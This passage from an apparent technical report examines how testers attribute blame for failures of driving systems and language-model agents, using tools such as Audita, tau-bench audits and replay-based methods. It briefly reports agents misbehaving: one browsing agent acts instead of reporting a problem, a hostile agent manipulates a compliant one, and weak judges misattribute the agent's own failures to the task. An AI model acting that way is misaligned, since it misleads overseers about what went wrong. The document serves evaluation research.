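where c is the expected cost of an action and N is a number larger than any of these costs. The overall degree of blameworthiness is the largest value over all the alternatives. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, δ is 1, but the cost of the alternative can bring Bob's blameworthiness close to 0. A larger N gives cost less weight, so a tester would want a large N for serious injuries.

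Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also allow the probabilities to differ from the agent's own. A driver who has drunk several beers may sincerely believe that an accident is unlikely, but they see no reason to judge him by that belief.

The formula can assign no blame to any member of a group, even when the group could have prevented the outcome. If S is justifiably certain that A will stop on the crossing, S's stop makes no difference to the chance of a blockage, so S's blameworthiness is 0. The same is true of A if A is justifiably certain that S will stop. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a similar problem with fishermen who each expect the others to overfish. They suggest first judging the group as a single agent, which could certainly have prevented the outcome, and then using Chockler and Halpern's measures to divide the blame. They leave the details to further research.

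### A pedestrian behind a parked van

Suppose S is driving at 10 m/s past a parked van when a pedestrian steps out from behind it, 15 m ahead. With a 1.0 s reaction time and braking at 6 m/s², S needs 10 + 10² / 12 ≈ 18.3 m to stop, so it hits the pedestrian at about 6.3 m/s. At 8 m/s, S would have needed only 13.3 m. S's speed was therefore a but-for cause of the collision.

Whether it was also careless depends on how likely someone was to step out. Suppose the chance is 1 in 10,000 on an ordinary street and 1 in 100 outside a school at drop-off time, always at a distance of 15 m. Driving at 10 m/s instead of 8 m/s then raises the risk of a collision by 0.0001 on the ordinary street and by 0.01 outside the school. Slowing down adds 1.25 s over a 50 m stretch. If N is equivalent to 5 s of delay, this delay reduces both figures by a quarter, to 0.000075 and 0.0075.

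If the tester judges with hindsight, knowing that the pedestrian stepped out, the faster speed gets the same degree, 1, on both streets before any allowance for cost. The tester should therefore use the beliefs that S should have had beforehand.

The figure is more useful for setting a duty than for counting violations, because even the 0.0075 outside the school is too small to be much use in a count. A team might decide that the risk near a school is too high and require S to pass parked vehicles there at no more than 8 m/s, with no such limit on ordinary streets.

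| Street | Pedestrian steps out at | Breach at 10 m/s? | Would 8 m/s have avoided a collision? | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15 m | No | Yes | A cause without fault |
| School | 15 m | Yes | Yes | At fault |
| School | 7 m | Yes | No | Careless, but not at fault for the collision |

In the last row, S would have reached the pedestrian before braking at either speed. But the breach raised the impact speed from 8 m/s to 10 m/s, so S is at fault if the violation is "impact above 9 m/s".

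The Santa Monica crash raises the same two questions, and the two federal agencies have roughly divided them. The NTSB is trying to determine the probable cause, while NHTSA is asking whether the car exercised appropriate caution, which is a question of breach. The earlier estimate that a car doing 15 mph would have stopped in time is relevant to causation, but it does not establish that 17 mph was careless. NHTSA is also examining what the car did after the impact, when separate duties apply, as they did in the Cruise dragging case.

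### Audita

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) combines a duty test with the Halpern-Pearl definition in a tool for systems of several AI agents, such as a language-model planner that directs warehouse robots. Each agent signs its messages, lists the earlier messages it acted on and states the effect it intends. The signatures protect the record against forgery, which matters more in a dispute between companies than in a simulation whose log the test team controls.

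Once someone defines the violation, the analysis has four steps:

1. *Check that the effect arrived.* The tool discards any command whose intended effect did not happen or did not contribute to the state that made the violation true. An order that a safety lock blocked drops out here.
2. *Grade the remaining commands.* The tool uses the modified Halpern-Pearl definition to find each set of commands X that forms a cause, together with the facts W that the test holds fixed. Each agent in X gets a degree of 1 / (|X| + |W|), and an agent that belongs to several such sets keeps its highest degree. A failure to send a required message counts as a variable too, so the tool can identify an omission as a cause.
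3. *Re-run the episode.* The tool removes the proposed cause and reports it only if the risk of the violation falls by at least a set margin.
4. *Apply the duties.* The tool finds an agent culpable only if it breached a duty and also has a degree above 0.

The third step gives an exact answer only if every component is repeatable, so Du and Chen run the replays one at a time. For components that vary between runs, the tool compares how often the violation occurs in each version and requires a larger fall. By their formula, with 100 runs of each version and a 5% error limit, the observed frequency must fall by the set margin plus about 30 percentage points.

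The fourth step is looser than negligence law, which requires the breach itself to have caused the harm. Suppose A enters properly 34.6 m ahead but forgets to signal, and S does nothing for 7 s. A's lane change is a cause, and A breached a duty, so A meets the formal condition for culpability. But a signal would have made no difference, because S was not responding to anything. A tester can fix this by replacing only the breach in the counterfactual run.

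### Audita's results

Du and Chen first tested the tool on language-model agents solving school mathematics problems. A planner divided the work, three solvers produced answers, an aggregator combined them and a verifier checked the result. The researchers injected faults, generated three sets of 480 cases and measured *responsibility error*, the distance between the degrees of responsibility a method reports and the true degrees. The language-model judge in the table reads the log and names a culprit.

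| Method | Responsibility error |
|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 0.589 |
| Changing one step at a time | 0.408 |
| Audita without its duty step | 0.408 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 |
| Audita, with access to the correct answers | 0.170 |
| Audita, without the correct answers | 0.159 |

The "true" degrees use Du and Chen's own definition, under which only an agent that breached a duty can be responsible. A method that reports causes without considering duties will therefore score badly however well it finds causes. Audita also does slightly better without the correct answers, because with them it treats a solver's honest mistake as a breach even if the solver followed every duty, which the definition does not.

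The lead over the Shapley value is small. The two errors vary by about 0.04 across the three sets of cases, and the Shapley value had the lower error (0.041 against 0.111) with the weakest of the three language models tested.

The second test used *CulpaBench*, a benchmark of more than 1,000 simulated incidents in a facility with several robots, where a typical violation is a robot coming within 0.5 m of a person. Audita made no errors on any of the benchmark's five main types of incident. Without the duty step, its average error was 0.367, worse than the 0.303 of the best language-model judges. Much of Audita's advantage on this benchmark therefore comes from using the same definition of fault as the benchmark.

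The result for accidents with no culprit depends less on that definition. In 300 incidents caused by an outside event, Audita identified no culprit. The language-model judges picked one every time, although they were allowed to answer "NONE". They used Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model far behind today's best, so a current model might do better. Still, a test team that uses a language model to sort violations should include some accidents with no culprit, to check whether the model ever finds nobody at fault.

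Omissions were also difficult for the judges. In 74 further incidents, a machine struck a worker during maintenance because nobody had sent the required order to halt. Every command the agents did send was proper. Audita identified the missing order each time. The judges blamed an innocent agent in 67% to 100% of runs unless the prompt listed the silent agent as a candidate.

CulpaBench is a weaker test of preemption than the perfect score suggests. In its preemption cases, something has already permanently stopped the first dangerous command, so removing the second command prevents the violation. An ordinary but-for test is enough to identify the cause, and the method that changes one step at a time also made no errors. In harder cases, a backup cause could still produce the violation, like car B close behind S. A re-run would then confirm S as a cause only if the tool held fixed the fact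 that B had not struck first.

Du and Chen prove that holding facts fixed never affects the grades in their scenarios. These scenarios are *monotone*, meaning that an extra harmful command or omission never prevents a violation. In such models, the Halpern-Pearl test reduces to the set-based but-for test that Aryan and colleagues use, which finds the smallest set of necessary changes.

Du and Chen based the scenarios on 42 public records of robot accidents. None involved overdetermination. Whenever several failures contributed to an accident, all of them were necessary. This suggests that the but-for test may be adequate for many real accidents. But 42 records are too few to show that overdetermination is rare, and simulated traffic full of badly behaved cars could well produce more of it.

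The tool's reliance on messages also limits what it can detect. When the researchers moved 31% of the agents' coordination outside the recorded channel, the tool missed 0.157 of the responsibility, although it did not blame anyone wrongly as a result. Cars influence one another mainly through their positions, so a driving test would have to log what each car observed and treat those observations as its inputs. Computing time roughly doubles with each additional command the tool considers, from 0.92 s for eight commands to about a minute for fourteen.

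### When others make a compliant agent a cause

Du and Chen also show that other agents can turn a compliant agent into a genuine cause of harm. A hostile agent can make its own harmful behaviour depend on something the compliant agent ordinarily does. The harm would then not have happened if the compliant agent had not done its job, so the compliant agent's conduct passes the but-for test. A hostile agent can also rearrange the circumstances so that harm which would have happened anyway now depends on the compliant agent.

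Improving the causal test or the log would not solve this, because the counterfactual is true and an accurate re-run will confirm it. The relevant difference is that the compliant agent broke no rule. In 600 simulated incidents of this kind, the compliant agent's degree of responsibility rose to 1 every time, but Audita never classified it as culpable. The second result follows from the tool's rules, which require a breach by the accused agent for culpability, so the experiment mainly checks that the software applies those rules correctly.

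The tool can also identify who made the arrangement. It replaces other agents' departures from a declared reference policy with the actions that policy specifies, and finds the smallest set of replacements after which the harm no longer depends on the compliant agent.

Driving tests can produce the same pattern without hostile intent. A program that searches for crashes may find traffic scenarios in which another vehicle hits S only if S yields correctly. Yielding is then a but-for cause of every crash the program finds, and a tester who counted causes alone would push the developers to make S yield less.

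A breach requirement excuses honest mistakes, so a safety test that uses it could miss serious defects. For example, if S misjudges A's distance and brakes as soon as it believes there is danger, its own record looks faultless. Du and Chen prove that if compliant agents can make harmful mistakes, no standard based only on the agents' records can both clear every compliant agent and catch every wrong output that caused harm.

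The tester can avoid this problem because the simulator contains A's true position. The rule can require S to brake within 1.0 s of A entering the lane, rather than within 1.0 s of S detecting it. The perception error then leads to a breach. The rule should still excuse S when working sensors could not have detected A, for example because a van blocked their view.

### How people assign blame

People seem to consider breach as well. In three studies, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025, *Who's to Blame?*) gave 628 participants short stories about automated driving, medicine and military decisions. In the stories, a human and a machine acted independently and harm followed. Participants blamed agents that had violated a norm more than those that had not, and the difference was similar for humans and machines.

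In the third study, the more blame one agent received, the less the other received. This pattern is closer to a Shapley value than to Chockler and Halpern's degree, under which one agent's score does not limit another's.

Judgements change when a human and an AI take turns at one task. In *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg showed 50 people 16 simulated commutes in which a human and an AI shared the driving and arrived late. The human knew about road closures, the AI knew about congestion, and partway through the human decided who would drive the rest. The commutes came in pairs that looked the same, but the opposite decision would have got them there on time in only one commute of each pair.

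Participants gave the human about 6.5 points more responsibility on a 100-point scale when the other decision would have worked. The 95% interval runs from −0.75 to 13.78, so the effect is uncertain. They also held the human more responsible for a decision that was wrong given what the human knew at the time, while the AI's average rating stayed the same.

A model that combined the counterfactual outcome with how expected the other decision was matched average judgements of the human's responsibility well, with a correlation of 0.83. A simpler measure, the number of steps the AI had driven, worked better for judgements of the AI's responsibility, with a correlation of 0.96, although those judgements varied little between commutes. Individual participants differed widely, and time spent driving was the best predictor of the human's responsibility for 21 of the 50.

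The contrast with Meier and colleagues may arise because their machines acted independently, whereas this AI assisted a human who had the final say. The evidence supports judging a system that drives alone by the same norms as a human driver. But a jury or the public may not follow a formal measure closely, and some people may blame a system simply because it was driving.

### Who writes the duties

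One objection is that a list of duties reflects the values of whoever writes it. Du and Chen's own results support this. When they kept the causal facts the same and changed the duty standard, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8% of cases.

The 8 m cut-in shows how much room a developer has. S took 1.5 s to react and hit A at about 4.4 m/s.

| S must react within | Breach? | Result if S had just complied | Finding for S |
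|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | Yes | No crash | At fault |
| 1.2 s | Yes | Crash at about 1 m/s | Careless, but not at fault for the crash |
| 1.5 s | No | The same crash | No breach |

A developer who knows that its software takes 1.5 s could choose the last standard and clear it completely.

One reply is that causal tests already depend on similar value judgements through the choice of reference behaviour. Writing the duties down at least lets outsiders see and dispute the choice. A critic can also apply a different standard to the same causal findings, though checking whether complying with that standard would have prevented the crash may require a new simulation run.

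The duties can also come from legislation instead of the designer. Lumen Learning's legal textbook describes *negligence per se*, a doctrine in every US state under which a legislature's minimum standard can settle whether a duty was breached. If the standard is meant to protect certain people and breaking it harms one of them, the defendant is negligent without further argument about what a reasonable person would have done. Speed limits and rules against stopping on a crossing could supply a simulation's duties in the same way.

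This only partly answers the objection, because written law covers speeding better than it covers caution. Where the law gives no clear rule, it would be better if someone who does not work for the developer set the duty.

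## Simulations with language-model agents

Duties are harder to write for a customer-service agent than for a car, because conversations have no equivalent of speed limits or right of way, but tests of these agents raise the same question of blame. In tau-bench, a widely used benchmark, one language model plays an airline or shop assistant and another plays the customer. The assistant has a policy document and tools for changing records, while the customer has private instructions about what to ask for. A program grades the run, mainly by comparing the final database with the expected one. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom domain in which the customer also has tools, such as a switch for the phone's airplane mode. In all three domains, a mistake by the simulated customer can produce the same failing grade as a mistake by the assistant.

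### The wrong reference number

Suppose the system under test, S, is a booking agent. A simulated customer has instructions to cancel their flight to Rome, booking R41, but types R14, their flight to Oslo. S cancels the Oslo flight without reading the details back. The violation is "S cancels a flight other than the one to Rome". The reference behaviour is for S to read out the destination and wait for a yes, and for the customer to give the right number.

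| Run | Number given | Does S check? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | R14 | No | S cancels the Oslo flight |
| S replaced | R14 | Yes | The customer corrects the number; no violation |
| Customer replaced | R41 | No | No violation |
| Both replaced | R41 | Yes | No violation |

The four-run test gives the verdict "joint", since correcting either side prevents the violation. But the second row depends on the customer's answer to a question that S never asked in the recording. Log replay can't supply that answer, so the tester has to keep the customer's policy and let the customer's model reply. If the simulated customer agrees to cancel the Oslo flight, the violation remains and the verdict becomes "others alone".

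The task may also be at fault. In *J-tau*, a Japanese version of the benchmark, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) describe tasks in which the customer's instructions don't contain enough information to choose between several payment cards. The agent has to pick one, and can match the expected answer only by luck. A violation caused by such a gap is not the fault of any participant in the simulation.

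Customers' mistakes can also help S. *SEATauBench* (2026), a version for Southeast Asian languages, has a separate label for user errors that let the agent succeed when it should not have. A test team that investigates only failures will miss these errors.

### How often simulated users go wrong

Barres and colleagues had two annotators review each of 200 conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both roles. They checked whether every customer turn followed the guidelines and the customer's instructions, used any tools correctly and fit the natural flow of the conversation. They called an error critical if it made the task impossible to complete. The last column below is a rough estimate, calculated by dividing the critical error rate by the GPT-4.1 agent's failure rate in the main experiments.

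| Domain | Conversations | Critical errors | Other errors | Agent's failure rate | Critical errors / failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 13 | 34 | 44% | 30% |
| Retail | 50 | 6 | 14 | 26% | 46% |
| Telecom | 50 | 3 | 5 | 66% | 9% |

In retail, a critical error rate of 12% could account for nearly half of the failures. As agents improve, the simulated customer's errors will make up a growing share of the remaining failures. Barres and colleagues attribute the lower error rate in telecom to the customer's tools, which limit what the customer can do and base its reports on the phone's actual state.

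Other audits are hard to compare because they count different things. *AURA* (2025) reports that a customer played by GPT-4o departed from its instructions in 11 of 50 airline conversations (22%), whether or not this affected the result. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), two annotators with customer-service expertise found critical errors in 4 of 194 conversations (2%). *AppWorld-UL* (2026) counts individual replies and reports that 4 of 312 were wrong (1.3%). At that rate, if errors were independent, a conversation with ten replies would have a 12% chance of containing at least one error.

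### Correcting the scores

Yano and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to sort failed runs by cause. The results for two agents in the retail domain show how much the sorting can matter. The final column excludes failures that GPT-5.6 Sol attributed to the simulated customer or the evaluation.

| Agent | Passed | Failed: agent | Failed: customer | Failed: evaluation | Score | Score without others' failures |
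|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 279 | 23 | 36 | 4 | 81.6% | 92.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 291 | 29 | 16 | 6 | 85.1% | 90.9% |

Qwen has the better raw score, but GLM is slightly ahead after the correction. That lead depends on labels from a model that read the transcripts without re-running anything, and a customer's mistake doesn't prove that the agent would otherwise have succeeded.

Excluding these failures doesn't make a simulated customer equivalent to a real one either. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) reports that agents succeeded in 61% of τ²-bench conversations with human users, and in 75% when failures attributed to the user or the environment were excluded. With Llama 3.1 8B as an uncalibrated simulated user, the figures were 40% and 53%. The gap between human and simulated users stayed at about 22 points. A simulated customer may make a task harder, for example by being vague,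 without doing anything a reviewer would label an error.

In that analysis, GPT-5.6 Terra proposed a cause for each failure and a researcher reviewed it. The researcher changed only one of 100 labels in the third batch, although seeing the model's answer first may have encouraged agreement. The analysis attributed 21% of failures in conversations with human users to the user, far below the 62.2% reported in *Lost in Simulation* (2026). That paper attributes 48.9% of failures to the agent when users are simulated, compared with 24.5% when they are human.

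Excluding failures can also hide an agent's own defects. Yano and colleagues found that tau-bench treated empty replies and malformed tool calls as infrastructure errors, retried them up to three times and dropped the run if they persisted. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, scored 93.3% on the airline tasks under this rule, but 28.7% when its invalid outputs counted as failures. Automatic sorting of failures can also wrongly excuse the agent. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes a tool that lets a model execute code before deciding whether a software task or the agent was at fault. Its best version came close to human agreement, but weaker models too often attributed the agent's failures to the task.

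### Finding the faulty step from a transcript

When several language-model agents work together and fail, engineers want to know which agent caused the failure and at which step. The Who&When benchmark tests whether a model can find the *decisive error*, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. This is a but-for test that picks the earliest cause when there are several. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, reports that the best method for identifying the agent was right in 53.5% of cases, and the best method for identifying the step in only 14.2%.

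Current models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several by direct prompting in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. GPT-5.6 Terra found the right step in 52.4% of the automatically generated logs, which average 9 steps. On the hand-crafted logs, which average 29, Claude Opus 4.8 did best at 39.3%. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent most often, in 66.7% of the generated logs and 82.1% of the hand-crafted ones. These percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 and 28 logs, so a single log could change the order of the leading models on the hand-crafted set.

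The labels are uncertain too. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 of the benchmark's cases in *DoVer* and considered the labels of 14 doubtful. In nine of these, the agents had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own possible decisive error. In the other five, poor coordination made it unclear which agent to blame. In one of those five, a supervising agent told a web-browsing agent to click a control that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. GPT-5 matched the official label in 53% of the clear cases but only 7% of the doubtful ones, so some of its apparent errors may be reasonable answers.

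Failed runs often contain no decisive wrong action. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failed tau-bench runs and looked for the first change to the database after which the correct actions could no longer reach the goal. Only 66 runs (11.1%) had one. In the others, the agent stopped or handed the customer to a human while success was still possible, so the failure was an omission. Labeling the point where the agent gave up as the decisive step makes the answer easy to guess. Always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time across the benchmark splits they tested, but its accuracy fell to near chance on failures with a decisive step that replay could confirm.

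### Labels made by injecting errors

*Who&When Pro* creates failures with a known cause, so it needs no human judgement. Its pipeline replays a successful run exactly up to a chosen step, injects one error and lets the agents continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), which uses the benchmark for training, the pipeline keeps a run only if the injected error makes it fail. The pipeline produced 12,326 failed runs from 26 source benchmarks and 15 agent frameworks, covering text, images and video.

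The label has a sound causal basis, since the original run succeeded without the error. But chance can produce a wrong label if the agents don't always behave the same way. If they would fail 20% of the time from that point without the injection, a harmless injection would appear to cause a failure in 20% of cases. Repeated runs from the same step without the injection would measure this baseline failure rate.

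Injecting an error also leaves traces that a classifier can learn to detect. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-based classifier that classified each step without comparing it with the rest of the run. It found the injected error in all 311 runs of one text-game agent, whereas GPT-4.1 found it in 58.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2%. In the same runs, the agent's written reasoning nearly always stopped after the injected step, so choosing the last step with reasoning was right 99.7% of the time.

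Models that Xu and Gao trained on these labels scored at least 99.7%. When the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error, the trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 points, while untrained models' scores fell by at most 9. The trained models had apparently learned to detect where the reasoning stopped, which would be useless for diagnosing an ordinary failure.

Another benchmark, AFTraj, contains 108 injected failures and 55 natural ones. A word-based classifier and GPT-4.1 both scored 50.3% overall, but the classifier did better on injected failures (65.7% against 48.1%) and much worse on natural ones (20.0% against 54.5%). A test team should therefore check an attribution tool on natural failures before using it to excuse S.

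### Causal Agent Replay

Instead of asking a model to judge the transcript, a tester can change a step and run the agents again. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, treats each run as a structural causal model. At step k, the agent has a state (its instructions, tools and message history), chooses an action with some randomness, and receives an observation such as a tool's reply. A scoring function rates the final outcome. The method then tests each step as follows:

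1. Keep all the actions before step k as recorded and restore the agent's state.
2. Let the same model choose its action at step k again, with no change to its instructions.
3. Continue to the end, letting the model make all later choices afresh.
4. Repeat this many times and calculate how often the run fails.
5. Compare that rate with the recorded outcome and calculate a confidence interval for the difference.

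In the booking example, suppose S skips the check 40% of the time in this situation, and the customer always corrects the number when asked.

| Step that S chooses again | Failure rate | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Look up reference R14 | 40% | 60 points |
| Decide to cancel without checking | 40% | 60 points |
| Call the cancellation tool | 100% | 0 |
| Confirm the cancellation | 100% | 0 |

The lookup did no harm. It appears to matter only because repeating it also gives S another chance to make the later decision correctly. Shah handles this with a *point-of-commitment rule*, which selects the latest step whose effect is distinguishable from zero. In this case, the rule selects the decision to cancel without checking, which is also where an engineer would look.

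Resampling compares S with its own usual behaviour, so it can miss a consistent defect. If S always skipped the check, every row would show a 100% failure rate, and the method would find no cause. The tester would need another of Shah's operations, which can force a particular action, change an observation, edit the message history or switch to a different model. Forcing S to check would test S's conduct against the reference, and changing R14 to R41 in the history would test the customer's conduct in the same way.

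Single-step effects also overcount when a failure requires two mistakes. Suppose two steps both went wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time when the agent chooses again. Resampling the first step also re-rolls the second, so the failure rate drops to 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, an effect of 0.91. Resampling only the second gives an effect of 0.70. The two effects add up to 1.61, although the whole failure accounts for only 0.91. Shah therefore also calculates Shapley values, treating the steps as the players. Each of the two steps gets

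½ (0.30 − 0.09) + ½ (1 − 0.30) = 0.455

To limit computation, the tool estimates these values from random orders of the steps instead of trying every combination. In a synthetic model with this structure and a third, irrelevant step, it estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the first two steps and about 0 for the third. In a second synthetic model, where only the middle of three steps mattered, the point-of-commitment rule correctly selected that step.

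These tests confirm that the estimators work when the causes are few and known, but they don't show how well the method works on long conversations, where many decisions may interact and a small change in wording can alter everything that follows. Shah's demonstrations use mock tools, because repeating a real refund or email would have consequences outside the test. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that Shah proposes reporting how often replayed actions match the originals but gives no figure.

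### Testing a proposed repair: DoVer

DoVer tests a suspected error by correcting it. It divides a failed log into separate attempts, uses a model to identify a faulty step in each, and turns the diagnosis into a new plan or a clearer instruction for another agent. It then restores a checkpoint, makes the edit and runs the system three times. A diagnosis counts as validated if at least two runs succeed. It counts as refuted if the agents follow the new instruction in at least two runs but make little or no further progress.

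Ma and colleagues tested this on Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs several others, using tasks from two collections, AssistantBench and GAIA.

| Tasks | Diagnoses tested | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench, from Who&When | 72 | 11 | 3 | 10 | 48 |
| GAIA, from Who&When | 99 | 16 | 5 | 21 | 57 |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 22 | 8 | 15 | 18 |

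Overall, the experiments refuted almost as many diagnoses (46) as they validated (49), which is a good reason not to blame an agent for a failure just because a model flagged its step as suspicious. More than half of the diagnoses remained inconclusive, often because an agent couldn't carry out the new instruction. In one case, DoVer told the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but the agent had no tool for doing so. After the researchers added that tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer solved three previously inconclusive cases.

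A validated repair doesn't always identify the original cause. A more detailed instruction from the supervising agent might compensate for a weak browsing agent whose error caused the failure. Some repairs will also succeed by luck. If an unedited run from the same checkpoint succeeded 30% of the time, at least two of three runs would succeed in about 22% of cases even if the edit did nothing. Comparing each repair with unedited runs would separate luck from a real effect.

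### Imagined and executed counterfactuals

Many attribution methods use counterfactual language without running the counterfactual. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a model write corrected versions of the steps up to a certain point, attach the original later steps, and predict the outcome. The later messages therefore stay the same even though the earlier ones have changed, which is the language-model equivalent of log replay. In the booking example, S would ask whether to cancel the Oslo flight, and the transcript would then continue as if S had not asked.

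*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses a model to organise the log into subtasks and dependencies, then traces errors backwards and discards those that the agents later corrected. It found the right step in 52.0% of the automatically generated Who&When cases and 29.3% of the hand-crafted ones. The method may help an engineer choose where to look, but it relies on the model's judgement of what another action would have changed.

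Executed runs provide stronger evidence because the agents and tools respond to the change, but they are slower and need a working copy of the environment. *AgenTracer* combines the approaches. It creates labels through counterfactual replay and injected faults, then trains a small model to diagnose new failures from their transcripts. Pakhomov and Nijkamp accept such shortcuts if researchers validate them against executed interventions on a representative set of cases. For a safety score, it seems sensible to use the faster method to identify possible causes and to require an executed run before excusing a serious failure.

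### What differs from driving

Testers of driving systems can take duties from traffic law, but there is no general rule for how much an agent should trust a customer. A booking agent that accepts R14 without question may be efficient under one company's policy and careless under another's. The policy document in tau-bench sets out some duties, but only for the assistant. A tester who wants to judge the simulated customer, a tool or a second AI agent has to write duties for them too, as Audita requires.

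Repeated runs cost money as well as time. At the 2025 prices reported by Barres and colleagues, a conversation with GPT-4.1 in both roles cost about $0.145. Repeating each version in the four-run test five times would cost an affordable $2.90 per failure. Attributing a failure to individual steps can cost much more. Ten steps have 1,024 combinations, and 20 full runs of each would cost nearly $3,000, so methods such as Shah's have to sample combinations. Long research or programming tasks would cost far more per run.

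Hosted models are also difficult to replay exactly, because the provider controls the computation. Even at the setting meant to remove random choice, the way a provider groups requests can change rounding errors and therefore the reply. Some current models do not let the user choose that setting. A tester can save the random state of the simulated environment, as the earlier snapshot measurements showed, but usually cannot save that of a hosted model. Shah found that a model running locally, with a fixed seed and one request at a time, replayed exactly.

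Without that control, a single re-run is weak evidence of what caused a recorded failure. If S cancels the right flight on the second attempt, the customer's corrected number may have made the difference, or S may have happened to check this time. As with a noisy driving simulator, the tester has to compare failure rates over repeated runs with and without the correction. If S cancels the wrong flight in 18 of 20 unchanged runs and in 1 of 20 with the right number, the customer's error clearly matters. If the counts are 8 and 6, the tester can't tell from these runs whether the error made any difference.
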